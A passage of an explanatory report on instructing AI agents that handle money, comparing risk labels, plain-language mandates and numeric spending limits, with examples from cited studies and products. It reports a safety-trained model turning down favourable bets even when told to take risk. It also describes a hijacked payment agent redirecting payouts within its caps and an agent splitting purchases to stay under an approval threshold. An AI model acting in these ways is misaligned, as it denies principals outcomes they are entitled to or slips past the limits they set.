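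The gap was smaller when the models had to act for these people. When Llama3-8B divided $10 between a stock fund and government bonds, it put an average of $6.33 into stocks for men and $5.11 for women. In a harder task, the models compared gambles with a list of sure sums. When prospect theory was fitted to these choices, the results no longer differed between men and women or between age groups.

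Liu and colleagues see this as a failure to adapt to the individual in complex decisions, though losing a stereotype isn't a failure in itself. The result suggests that a description can strongly affect the answer to a simple question and have no effect on the answer to a harder one. Dana's label could fail in the same way, and a simple test question wouldn't reveal it.

Wealth and experience can affect a model as much as an explicit risk label. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026), three models answered Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire 100 times for each description. Higher scores mean more risk tolerance.

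| Description of the investor | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

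The direct risk labels produced the right order in all three models. But Gemini and Llama gave lower scores to an investor with below-average wealth than to one described as risk-averse. The effect of experience is easier to justify, because the questionnaire gives points for investment knowledge and for owning riskier investments. Gemini also gave the risk-seeking investor a shorter investment horizon than the risk-averse one, while GPT-4o gave the risk-seeking investor a longer one.

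Describing a person as poor can also make a model less cautious. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The poor personality adopted a risk-seeking strategy in 85% of rounds and kept playing 34 times as long as the rich one. The prompts also told the rich personality to preserve its wealth and the poor one to take calculated risks, so wealth alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, a model won't necessarily be cautious with a poor person's money.

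Whoever sets up Dana's agent should leave her age and sex out of the prompt for decisions that don't require them. Telling the model to ignore them may not be enough. Ren and colleagues tried several such instructions to prevent unwanted effects on choices such as colour, and none worked reliably. It is better to test whether the agent's choices change when only the principal's sex is changed. Age and wealth can matter for risk capacity, but the prompt should state the relevant fact directly, for example that Dana needs $45,000 for a house in 18 months.

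### When a label is enough

Dana can write a label in seconds, and anyone can read it and object to it. The same label can cover flights, hotels and a used van, without a separate formula for each. In most of these experiments, direct labels put agents in the right order. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews research on agents that buy things for people. It concludes that descriptions of the user can help in simple tasks, but warns that models follow them inconsistently, especially when the user's preferences are unusual.

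A label is therefore enough when the agent only has to lean in the right direction and going too far would do little harm. If "a cautious traveller" makes the agent book a three-hour connection when two hours would do, Dana loses an hour. A short menu of options also limits how far the agent can go wrong. Choosing the most cautious of the robo-adviser's five portfolios would cost her the equivalent of $240 a year, compared with $640 for putting everything in bonds.

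Some "moderately cautious" people should accept the $20,000 offer and others should refuse it, so a label isn't enough. For such decisions, a provider could test several labels and keep the one that produces the right choices, much as Okada and colleagues kept three of their eight descriptions. To test each label, the provider would offer the agent an even chance of losing $10,000 or gaining some larger sum, and raise the possible gain until the agent accepted.

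| Smallest gain the agent accepts | Gamma it corresponds to with $50,000 in savings |
|---|---|
| $16,700 | 2 |
| $25,600 | 3 |
| $88,700 | 4 |

Dana's provider would want a label that makes the agent start accepting at about $25,600. If no label does, the provider could add reasons or example gambles to the prompt, or fine-tune the model. If a label works, the provider would still need to test it on other kinds of decision, and retest it whenever it changed the model.

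## Writing a plain-language mandate

A mandate tells the agent what the job is for and which loss matters most, so the agent doesn't have to guess what a person with a given label would do. Suppose Dana wants a used van and tells her agent only that she is cautious. It could buy the cheapest van, which puts less of her money at stake, or a more expensive one with a warranty. If she writes that she needs the van for work on Monday and that a breakdown would be worse for her than overpaying by $500, the agent knows to choose the one with the warranty. She can also add exceptions, such as a price below which the warranty isn't worth having, and say what the agent should do when it is unsure.

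In September 2026 Robinhood gave all of its roughly 29 million customers access to trading agents that they can instruct in plain English (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). "Buy $200 of Ford stock" leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, but Robinhood also suggests having an agent "look for opportunities while you sleep", which leaves the agent to decide what counts as an opportunity and how much of the customer's money to risk on it.

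### The investment policy statement

Human advisers have a standard document for this purpose. An investment policy statement sets out how an adviser should manage a client's money, and the two agree on it before they invest anything. Layouts vary, but most statements cover the same ground:

- **Purpose.** What the money is for, and who depends on it.
- **Authority.** Which decisions the adviser can make alone, and which need the client's approval.
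- **Objectives.** The return the client is aiming for and the risk they accept. A good statement separates willingness to take risks from capacity.
- **Constraints.** When the client will need the money, how much must stay easy to sell, taxes, and personal exclusions such as tobacco shares.
- **Target mix.** The share in each type of investment, with a range around it. Stocks might have a target of 50% and be free to drift between 45% and 55%.
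- **Review.** How often the two will revisit the statement, and which events, such as a divorce, should prompt them to do it sooner.

The statement is most useful in a crash, because the client and adviser decided what to do while calm. An AI agent may not panic, but Dana might message it at midnight to sell everything. The agent then needs a rule for whether that message overrides what she wrote earlier.

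These statements can be short because a trained professional reads them. When a statement calls for "prudent" investments, law and custom give the word a meaning, and an adviser who ignores it can be sued. Dana's agent may have no such duty to her, so her mandate has to spell out more.

### Two mandates for Dana

Suppose Dana writes "Grow my savings but be careful." Nearly every word leaves the agent a choice.

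| Dana's words | What the agent has to decide |
|---|---|
| "Grow" | How fast, and by when? |
| "my savings" | Only the $50,000, or her house and future salary too? |
| "but" | Which aim wins when growth and care conflict? |
| "be careful" | About temporary falls in price, permanent losses or running out of cash? |
| (Nothing) | When should it ask her? |

In the crash from the robo-adviser example, stocks fall by 30% and Dana's half-and-half portfolio shrinks to $42,500. On one reading, being careful means preventing further losses, so the agent sells all the stocks. On another, it means keeping the level of risk steady, so the agent rebalances by buying $3,750 more. Both readings are reasonable. The first agent leaves her with $42,500 whatever stocks do next. The second leaves her with about $51,600 if stocks return to their old price, and about $36,100 if they fall another 30%.

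A stronger mandate might read:

> This $50,000 is all my savings. It's for my retirement, which is at least 20 years away, but I'd also live on it if I lost my job. Aim for growth, with half in a broad stock fund and half in bonds. The worst outcome would be losing my job and having less than $15,000 I could use straight away. I'd rather miss several good years than risk that. I can live with temporary falls in the stock fund. After a fall, restore the half-and-half mix. If I tell you to sell everything during a fall, remind me that I wrote this and wait a day before you do it. Don't buy shares in single companies. Use these examples to judge other risks. I'd refuse an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $10,000, but I'd accept if the gain were $28,000. I'd happily take an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $100. If I mention a house, a new job or an illness, ask me what has changed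 before you next trade. If you're unsure what I'd want, choose something we can undo, and ask.

Under this mandate, the agent responds to the crash by buying $3,750 of stocks, even if Dana is frightened, unless she still wants to sell a day later. The examples come from the answers she gave when her agent measured her risk tolerance, and they convey her gamma without using the word. They don't cover what she would do with a possible gain of $24,000, so the agent should ask her.

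### How models respond to worded caution

If the agent turns out too bold, Dana might add "be a bit more risk-averse". In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) tested how a model responds to this kind of adjustment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each associated with one concept. This let them see which concepts were active and turn any of them up or down.

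Researchers asked Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, to choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and US government bonds. Then they told it to be 10% more risk-averse than usual, then 20%, and so on. Its probability of choosing the bonds rose in abrupt jumps. When they kept the wording the same and turned up a feature for caution, the probability rose smoothly. GPT-5.5 also responded to the instructions in jumps, even when the researchers raised the percentage in smaller steps.

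Telling the small model to be 100% more risk-averse raised activity related to risk aversion the most, but it also changed activity related to topics that had nothing to do with Dana's kind of request, such as passive investing. The largest of these side effects was about half the size of the intended change.

The side effects can lead to plainly bad choices. Chen and colleagues offered the model two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. As they strengthened the instruction to be risk-averse, the model eventually switched to the $7 million project. Turning up the caution feature never caused this mistake. In another test, an instruction to be less risk-averse led the model to get the relationship between interest rates and bond prices wrong.

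Asking the agent to explain itself may not expose such errors. When the model rated which topics mattered to its economic forecasts, its ratings agreed only partly with the scan, and for 4 of the 14 forecasts there was no significant agreement.

These experiments give more reason to avoid adjusting an agent by degrees than to avoid mandates in general. Even a person wouldn't know what "30% more risk-averse" means, and the prompts didn't state a purpose that could have guided the model. The evidence about side effects comes from one small model. Still, Dana would do better to correct her agent with a new example or fact than with a stronger adjective.

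### Examples can mislead too

An example gamble isn't a safe fix in itself. *Engineering Simplicity* built its risk instructions around a coin toss worth $10 or nothing. The risk-averse version told agents that they would pay only $4 for the toss, the risk-neutral version $5, and the risk-seeking version $6.

The agents then bid on items worth up to $49 in the sealed-bid auction described earlier, where risk attitude shouldn't affect the best bid. With no risk instruction, four older models bid an average of $2.67 too little. The risk-averse instruction increased the shortfall to $4.71, while the risk-neutral one reduced it to $1.82. With the risk-seeking instruction, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid an average of $8.40 too much.

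The models also ranked schools in a matching system where an honest ranking is always best. The risk-averse instruction raised the share of school pairs they ranked in the wrong order from 4.2% to about 19%.

The coin toss would be a bad example for Dana even where risk attitude matters. With $50,000 in savings and a gamma of 3, she would pay almost exactly $5 for it. Someone with the same savings who would pay only $4 has a gamma of about 4,100 under the standard formula, and should put about $19 in stocks. The examples in a mandate should therefore use stakes like those the agent will face.

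Dana could also add a line telling the agent to ignore her examples when one option is better however things turn out. That would cover both the auction and the two projects. The instruction might not always work, because Ren and colleagues found that telling models to disregard part of a description was unreliable.

Telling an agent facts about the task seems to help more than telling it what attitude to take. When the researchers told the older models that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Prompting agents to consider the worst case for each bid raised the share of their written plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, but their bids hardly improved. If Dana writes "always think about the worst case", she may get more cautious explanations for the same trades.

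Newer models bid almost perfectly without help, but wording can still cause errors. Describing the payment rule as a "price to win" set by the other bidders raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70. It often treated the auction as one in which winners pay their own bid. GPT-5 did not make this mistake.

### The caution a model starts with

Where a mandate leaves a choice open, the agent's own tendencies help decide it. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) measured these tendencies in 50 language models. Each model answered five kinds of question about risk 100 times, including the 0-to-10 question from the German survey. The models' average answers to that question ranged from 0 to 8.11. Models that took more risk than others with a small sum generally did so with sums 10 or 100 times as large. But models from the same family could differ widely, so an update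 to Dana's model could change how her agent makes the choices her mandate leaves open.

Some models are also more consistent than others. Without a description of the investor, Gemini gave nearly the same answers to Cho and colleagues' questionnaire each time, while GPT's answers varied the most.

Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether safety training makes models more cautious. They trained five models further on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, none of them about investing. Across the five, a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

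To see whether instructions could undo this, they told one of the models, Mistral-7B, which attitude to take. In one task, they asked how much of its money it would put into a stock index fund, from 0 (none) to 10 (all), with the rest going into government bonds. Given the figures in the question, Dana's answer should be about 5.

| Instruction | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
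| Be risk-loving | 7.23 | 3.92 |
| Be risk-neutral | 4.32 | 3.43 |
| Be risk-averse | 3.56 | 3.61 |

After the training, the instruction made almost no difference. In another task, the model could bet any part of $10, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times its bet and a 67% chance of losing it. Each dollar bet would earn 15.5 cents on average, so Dana should bet all $10. The trained model bet nothing, even when told to be risk-loving.

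Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the caution can't easily be overridden, but their test on Mistral-7B doesn't show this for models in general. The model is small, and the extra training may have made it worse at following instructions. Its score on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70% to 17%. A version trained only on the harmlessness examples did follow instructions about risk, betting $9.00 when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, much more capable models, including Claude Opus 5, also changed their choices sharply in response to the risk labels.

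The cost of unwanted caution depends on the decision. For Dana, putting 39% of her savings in stocks instead of 50% would be as bad as losing about $30 a year. An agent that refused every bet would cost her far more.

An agent's forecasts can also make it cautious. Ouyang and colleagues asked models to predict companies' investment from transcripts of their earnings calls, and the heavily trained versions predicted too little investment. A mandate about risk attitude wouldn't correct a similar bias in an agent. The agent could follow Dana's examples exactly and still turn down good investments because it underestimated the chance of gaining.

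### When people write the instructions

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the prompts, but in *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), ordinary buyers and sellers wrote instructions for agents that then bargained on their behalf. The results were, if anything, more spread out than when people bargain for themselves, even though the agents shared the same technology. Each agent faced many opponents, and its results depended systematically on who had written its instructions. The writers' personality traits affected how the agents behaved, although nobody had told the agents about those traits.

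People also differ in how well they can get an agent to pursue their aims. The study's abstract, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls this ability "machine fluency" and warns that it could become a new source of inequality. Two people with a gamma of 3 could end up with quite different portfolios because one writes better instructions.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that the terms people set matter more than the bargaining style they request. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the employees' real belongings without consulting them, making 186 deals in the market that counted. Some employees had asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set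 asking prices about $26 higher. After allowing for that, their aggressive instructions had no significant effect. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay significantly less either.

The choice of model did affect prices. In parallel markets, Anthropic gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so Dana might not notice that a weaker model was costing her money.

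*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In 1,049 games among 15 agents, one agent was told to keep some money and another tried to persuade it to give some away. Which agent held the money explained about half of the variation in the amount given, and which agent was asking explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Rewriting the appeal made no real difference. Part of the gap may reflect how strictly each model obeyed the instruction to keep the money, which is a reason to test a mandate on the model that will carry it out.

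Tone can matter, though. In a February 2025 competition, people from around the world wrote prompts for agents that negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. According to MIT Sloan, warmth helped the agents reach deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the paper behind the competition, suggests that because models learn from human writing, they may respond to warmth much as people do. But a deal can have bad terms, and an agent that is too eager to agree could take on risks that Dana would refuse.

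### What no mandate can cover

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover every situation that might arise, and no real contract does. Much of the theory developed by Oliver Hart and others is about who gets to decide in the situations a contract leaves out. Ouyang and colleagues apply the idea to AI. A firm might try to use instructions to restore the risk attitude it wanted in a cautious model, but it can't anticipate every way in which safety training has changed the model's choices.

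Dana's stronger mandate is incomplete too. Suppose her employer offers her $2,000 of its shares for $1,700 if she agrees to keep them for a year. Her mandate forbids shares in single companies, so an agent that followed it literally would refuse. But she wrote that rule to avoid large losses, and she didn't think about a case like this one. The $1,700 is about 3% of her savings, and even if the shares are very volatile, the discount is worth about $280 to her after allowing for the risk.

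On the incomplete-contract view, the quality of the mandate matters less than it seems, because the agent will spend much of its time in situations the mandate doesn't cover. In such situations, law and professional custom guide a human adviser, and a court may later judge the adviser's decision. Dana's agent must rely mainly on what its model learned in training.

The reply is that capable models are good at filling gaps from context. Such a model can draw on information about employee share schemes, infer why Dana excluded single companies, and recognise that a small discounted purchase hardly conflicts with that aim. People leave most things unsaid when they instruct a competent assistant, and usually get what they wanted. If models can also work from incomplete instructions, a short mandate with clear purposes could work better than a long list of rules.

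One purchase in Project Deal supports both sides. An agent working from a short interview bought its owner a snowboard of exactly the model he already had. It had inferred his taste accurately but didn't know what he owned.

A more capable model will be better at predicting what people generally want, but it can't deduce private facts that nobody has told it. If Dana's employer is about to lay people off, buying its shares would be a mistake, since she could lose her job and much of the shares' value at the same time. She may have heard rumours of the layoffs that nobody has passed on to her agent. Her risk tolerance is also private. A good model might guess what most people would do with the $20,000 offer, but not what Dana would do.

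So the instruction to ask may be the most valuable line in the mandate. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on someone's behalf, sets two thresholds, so the agent can accept some terms alone but must get approval for others. In 30% of the test situations, the principal tightens the mandate partway through, and the agent must notice that its authority has changed. The benchmark takes its standard from American agency law, which requires a human agent to be loyal and candid and to stay within the authority the principal gave.

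An agent that asked about everything would be little help, so before acting it could work out what it would do under each plausible reading of the mandate. If every reading leads to the same action, it can go ahead. If the actions differ only slightly, it can choose the one that is easiest to reverse. After the 30% fall, one reading of "be careful" left nothing in stocks and the other left $21,250, a large enough difference that the agent should have asked. It should also ask about the employee shares, because the offer is worth $280 and answering takes Dana a minute.

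Asking is harder for a company whose agents bargain with thousands of suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation spreads systematic errors as well as gains across all those deals. A manager couldn't answer a question about every contract, but could answer once for each type of case, such as whether to accept a lower price from a supplier that often delivers late, and add the answer to the mandate.

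## Setting numeric limits

A model has to interpret every line of Dana's mandate, but a numeric limit can be enforced without the model. For example, her bank can refuse any payment over $200, even if the agent has misunderstood the mandate or been deceived by a fraudulent website.

### Kinds of limit

The simplest way to limit the agent's spending is to give it a separate account. Dana moves $5,000 into one and gives the agent access to nothing else. She can also cap each transaction, or cap the total over a month or a task. An approval threshold lets the agent spend more than a certain sum, but only if it asks her first and she agrees.

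Other limits apply to losses instead of payments. A maximum drawdown caps how far a portfolio may fall from its highest value so far. Value at risk is a loss that the portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability. If Dana wants "no more than a 5% chance of losing over $2,000", she is capping her value at risk at $2,000. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

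| Limit | Can software outside the model enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Money set aside | Yes, unless a trade can lose more than it cost |
| Cap per transaction | Yes, by checking one payment at a time |
| Cumulative cap | Yes, with a running total |
| Approval threshold | Yes |
| Maximum drawdown | Partly: prices can jump past it |
| Value at risk | Only with an estimate of the odds |
| Expected shortfall | Only with an estimate of the odds, including those of rare disasters |

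Suppose Dana sets a maximum drawdown of 10% on her $50,000 portfolio, half of which is in stocks. Her broker's software will sell her stocks when the portfolio falls to $45,000, which happens when stocks are down 20%. If stocks open 30% lower one morning, the software can't sell until the portfolio is already down to $42,500. The rule also conflicts with her mandate, under which the agent buys stocks after a fall. If stocks fell 20% and then recovered, the rule would leave her with $45,000 instead of $50,000.

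Limits based on probability are harder to enforce. Dana's limit is a 5% chance of a large loss, but the agent may not be able to tell from past data whether a gamble's chance is 4% or 6%. If the true chance is 6%, there is a 28% probability that 100 past cases will include four or fewer large losses. If the agent supplies the odds, the limit is only as reliable as the agent's forecasts.

### Robinhood's accounts for agents

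In May 2026, Robinhood launched separate accounts for AI agents. The main limit is the amount the customer deposits in the account, because the agent can trade only with that money, according to the launch statement (Robinhood, 2026). The app notifies the customer of each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. The agent cannot trade with money in the customer's other Robinhood accounts, but Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says it can read their balances, positions and order history.

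A companion credit card gives the agent its own virtual card number. Customers can approve each purchase or set a monthly limit, and Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* says the limit is required for anyone who turns approvals off. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* also describes an approval threshold, with the agent asking only about purchases above a chosen amount.

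Robinhood (2026) has customers approve each trade before the plain-English agents it added in September make it, unless they turn approval off. Roberts reports that customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. Finder notes that Robinhood is still rolling out approvals for outside agents and that not every customer has them.

Over 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts by then. In July, when there were about 70,000 accounts, The Information reported that customers were mostly using them for experiments, not as a replacement for their main accounts.

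Even with these controls, Dana could lose her whole deposit, and Robinhood warns that agents may be hard to stop in real time. If she deposits $5,000, she should keep at least $45,000, as long as the agent buys only investments that can't lose more than they cost. Robinhood added options trading soon after the launch, and its disclosures warn that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. Dana should check whether her agent can use those strategies.

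The balance also gives the agent no guidance on how to use the $5,000. An even chance of doubling or losing it would be as bad for her as losing $746 for certain. With approvals off, an agent could take that bet without breaking any limit.

### Signed permission to buy

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure sign-in. One of the examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a request for two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. If Dana made this request and then went to bed, the purchase would work roughly like this:

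1. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants and drafts a permission with her conditions.
2. A trusted screen, which no language model may operate, shows her the permission. She approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and this produces a signed record.
3. When tickets go on sale, the agent fills in the exact seats, seller and price, and signs with its own key.
4. The seller checks the tickets against her conditions, and the company that supplies her card details checks the payment. Either can refuse.

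AP2 calls these signed records "mandates", but they are data for a program to check, unlike the plain-language mandate Dana wrote for her savings. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a payment permission can include: a minimum and maximum for each payment, a total budget, how often the agent may pay, and which sellers, cards and dates it may use. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input. This applies even if the company doing the checking uses a language model for other work.

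A program can check "$1,000" but not "close to the main stage", so someone has to turn that phrase into a list of acceptable tickets. The standard payment conditions don't cover refunds, so they don't distinguish a refundable ticket from a non-refundable one at the same price. Developers can define new conditions, and a refund rule would be useful, but it wouldn't specify how much extra Dana would pay for a refundable ticket.

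Even a simple cap needs care with units. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. A program that read a limit of 20,000 cents as 20,000 dollars would let the agent spend up to 100 times the intended limit.

### When the limit allows the wrong option

Suppose Dana's only instruction about risk is "no more than a 5% chance of losing over $2,000", and her agent finds two investments.

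| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely result | 96% chance of gaining $1,500 | 90% chance of gaining $500 |
| Bad result | 4% chance of losing $30,000 | 10% chance of losing $2,500 |
| Average result | Gain of $240 | Gain of $200 |
| Chance of losing over $2,000 | 4% | 10% |
| Under the limit | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Certainty equivalent of Dana's wealth | $46,526 | $50,174 |

The limit allows A and forbids B, but Dana would want the opposite. On the scale used earlier, keeping her $50,000 has a utility of −2.00. Option A would leave her with either $51,500 (utility −1.89) or $20,000 (utility −12.50), for an expected utility of −2.31. Option B has an expected utility of −1.99, slightly better than doing nothing. Taking A would be as bad for her as losing $3,474, while B is worth $174 to her.

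She would refuse A even if she weren't especially cautious. With the same savings and a gamma of 1, she would value it at a loss of about $412. The limit fails because it depends only on the probability of losing more than $2,000, not on the size of the loss. It treats a 4% chance of losing $2,001 the same as a 4% chance of losing $30,000.

Value at risk can also discourage diversification. Suppose the agent could split option A into two independent investments of half the size, each with a 96% chance of gaining $750 and a 4% chance of losing $15,000. Dana would still refuse the split version, but its certainty equivalent would be higher, at $49,292, because the two investments probably wouldn't both lose. The chance that at least one loses is 7.8%, so the limit forbids the split version but allows the concentrated one.

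Expected shortfall catches the problem with A. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% in which she loses $30,000 and another 1% in which she gains $1,500, so the average loss is

(4 × $30,000 − 1 × $1,500) / 5 = $23,700

Option B loses $2,500 in every case in its worst 5%. If Dana capped her expected shortfall at $3,000, the agent could take B but not A. Splitting A in two would lower its expected shortfall to about $14,750, so this measure also reflects the benefit of diversification.

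She would have to choose the cap carefully, since a $2,000 cap would rule out both options. Even the $3,000 cap would be wrong for some bets. It would forbid a bet she would accept, an even chance of gaining $28,000 or losing $10,000, because expected shortfall ignores gains outside the worst 5% of cases. It would allow a bet with a 0.3% chance of losing all $50,000 and no change otherwise, because the loss averages $3,000 over the worst 5% of cases. At a gamma of 3, no gain could make up for that chance.

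### What happens when an agent optimises within a limit

A limit rules out some options but doesn't rank the rest, so the agent also needs a goal. If that goal is the highest average return, the agent has a reason to take as much risk as the limit allows.

Suppose Dana allows a 5% chance of losing more than $10,000 in a year. Under the earlier assumptions about stocks, and if returns follow a bell curve, the agent could put up to 81% of her savings in stocks. Her gamma implies she should hold 51%, and holding 81% instead would be as bad for her as losing about $216 a year. Lowering the limit to about $6,300 would bring the agent to 51%, but only under those assumptions. If the expected extra return on stocks fell from 5% to 1%, Dana should hold about 10% in stocks, but an agent using the $6,300 limit would still hold 44%.

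The problem remains even if the agent has Dana's own utility function. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) studied investors who maximise expected utility but must keep their value at risk below a limit. They found that these investors often take on more exposure to risky assets than investors without the limit, and lose more when losses occur.

For example, suppose next year will be an ordinary year, a weak year or a crash, and Dana's agent can buy contracts that each pay $1 in only one of these cases. Contracts that pay in a crash are expensive relative to their chance of paying, because that is when people most need the money. The agent spends her $50,000 on the mix that maximises her expected utility, first without a limit and then with her limit of at most a 5% chance of losing more than $2,000.

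| Next year | Chance | Price of $1 | Dana's wealth, no limit | Dana's wealth, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | $0.66 | $54,011 | $52,777 |
| Weak | 16% | $0.24 | $44,252 | $48,000 |
| Crash | 4% | $0.10 | $37,324 | $36,471 |

Without the limit, she has a 20% chance of losing over $2,000. To comply, the agent has to raise her wealth in a weak year to $48,000. It doesn't have to protect her in a crash, which has only a 4% chance, so it pays for the weak-year protection partly by buying fewer crash contracts. This raises her loss in a crash from $12,676 to $13,529. The limit is as bad for her as losing about $140, even though the agent knows her gamma exactly and follows the rule honestly.

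Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead of value at risk. They also find that the stock market becomes more volatile in downturns when many investors manage their value at risk, so a large provider has reason not to give every customer's agent the same limit. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that when prices can jump suddenly, an investor with a value-at-risk limit moves towards insuring the portfolio, and the limit does less to worsen the investor's losses.

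### How small transactions add up

A cap on each transaction doesn't limit total spending. With a cap of $200 per purchase, an agent could spend all of Dana's savings in 250 purchases. Agents can also act much faster than people. According to Robinhood, agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, about 200 times for each customer with an agent account, though that count includes looking up data as well as trading.

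The same applies to risk limits. Option A passes Dana's 5% limit each time the agent considers it separately. But if the agent took it twice, with independent results, she would have a 7.8% chance of losing far more than $2,000, and if it took it ten times, the chance would be 34%. The agent therefore has to apply the limit to everything it holds together, including earlier purchases.

Costs can also build up without any single bad trade. Suppose the agent moves $25,000 from one fund to another every trading day, and each switch costs 0.1%. Dana pays $25 a day, or $6,250 over 250 trading days. A spending budget might not limit these costs, because nearly all the money comes back into the account.

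An approval threshold has a similar gap. A code example in the *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards body BIAN, lets a purchasing agent spend up to £2,000 on office supplies but requires a person's approval above £500. If the software checks each purchase separately, the agent can split a £2,000 order into four £500 purchases without needing approval. It may do this without intending to evade the rule, for example because four suppliers are cheaper than one.

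Cumulative caps solve most of these problems, but they require a record of past spending. Under AP2, whoever checks a budget must add each new payment to the total already spent under that permission. Payments on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, can use similar rules. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes token allowances, which check each transfer against a preset limit, and programmable wallets, which can also enforce cumulative limits and limits on how often an agent pays.

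It can matter whether the limit counts money or payments. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that lets its agent make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The company approves one alternative recipient for each payout and lets the agent switch one payout to its alternative. The company then decides to switch the payout of 12, but a hijacked agent acts before the payment service can verify that decision.

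Suppose the company caps switched payouts at a total of 12 units, the lowest cap that still allows the largest payout to be switched. The agent can send the 12-unit payout to its old recipient and switch all three smaller payouts, so all 24 units go to the wrong places even though every payment is correctly signed and within the cap. If the company instead allows only one switch, at most 16 units can go to the wrong places. No rule can lower that maximum without blocking a legitimate plan or waiting for confirmation. In tests with other batches of payments, limiting the number of switches reduced the worst-case error by about 3% to 17%.

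### When agents overrun their budgets

An agent also spends money on its own computation, because most providers charge for each call to a model. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 of agents overrunning their budgets, across 21 software projects for building agents. If an agent keeps retrying a failed call, attempts that cost a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan searched public bug reports for overruns, so the cases show that overruns recur in independently built software but not how common they are.

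Many existing safeguards raise an alert only after the money has been spent. Checking the budget before each call works better, and it is easy for a single agent. In Khan's tests, a counter written in four lines of code kept spending within its cap in all 30 runs.

A spending limit can fail when an agent divides its work among several helpers that run at once. Suppose Dana's agent has a $1,000 budget and three helpers, each about to spend $600. All three check the balance before any has paid, see $1,000, and spend $1,800 in total. When Khan tested a similar case, a carelessly written spending counter exceeded its cap in all 30 runs, while one that made each helper wait its turn never did.

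A check made before a call has to estimate what the call will cost. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost to be safe, so an agent could run out of permitted budget with much of the money unspent. More accurate estimates took about one to two seconds per call. Spending is harder to cap this way for models whose hidden reasoning is billed, because the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover the reasoning. For those models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

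### The case for limits

Limits have these faults, but someone who knows nothing about Dana or the model can check them, which isn't true of labels or mandates. To test a $200 cap, Dana can ask the agent to buy something for $201 and see whether the bank refuses. An instruction to "be careful" is harder to test, and she might have to test it again after every update to the model.

A limit enforced outside the model also protects her if the agent misreads her mandate, her measured gamma is wrong, or a criminal takes control of the agent. Whatever the agent does with its $5,000 account, it can't reach the other $45,000. This matters more because her broker may have no duty to check whether the agent's trades suit her.

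Numeric limits suit risk capacity better than risk tolerance. If Dana needs $45,000 for a house, giving the agent access to no more than $5,000 protects that sum. Her risk tolerance, however, also depends on what she could gain. She would risk $10,000 for a good enough chance of gaining $28,000 but not for the same chance of gaining $20,000, and no single cap on losses can reproduce both choices.

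A tight limit can also do harm. Suppose Dana's flight is cancelled at midnight and the only hotel room left costs $230. A hard cap of $200 would leave her in the airport, while an approval threshold would let her approve the room from her phone. Thresholds are often better than hard caps for ordinary decisions, as long as the principal can answer in time. Hard caps are more useful for preventing losses that almost nothing could justify, and other formats can guide choices below the cap.

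The agent shouldn't be able to raise its own limits. AP2 has the principal approve conditions on the trusted screen, and Robinhood lets only the customer change the card's spending limit. When a payment fails because of a limit, the agent should tell Dana what it was trying to buy and why, and shouldn't try to split the purchase.

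## Giving the agent a utility function

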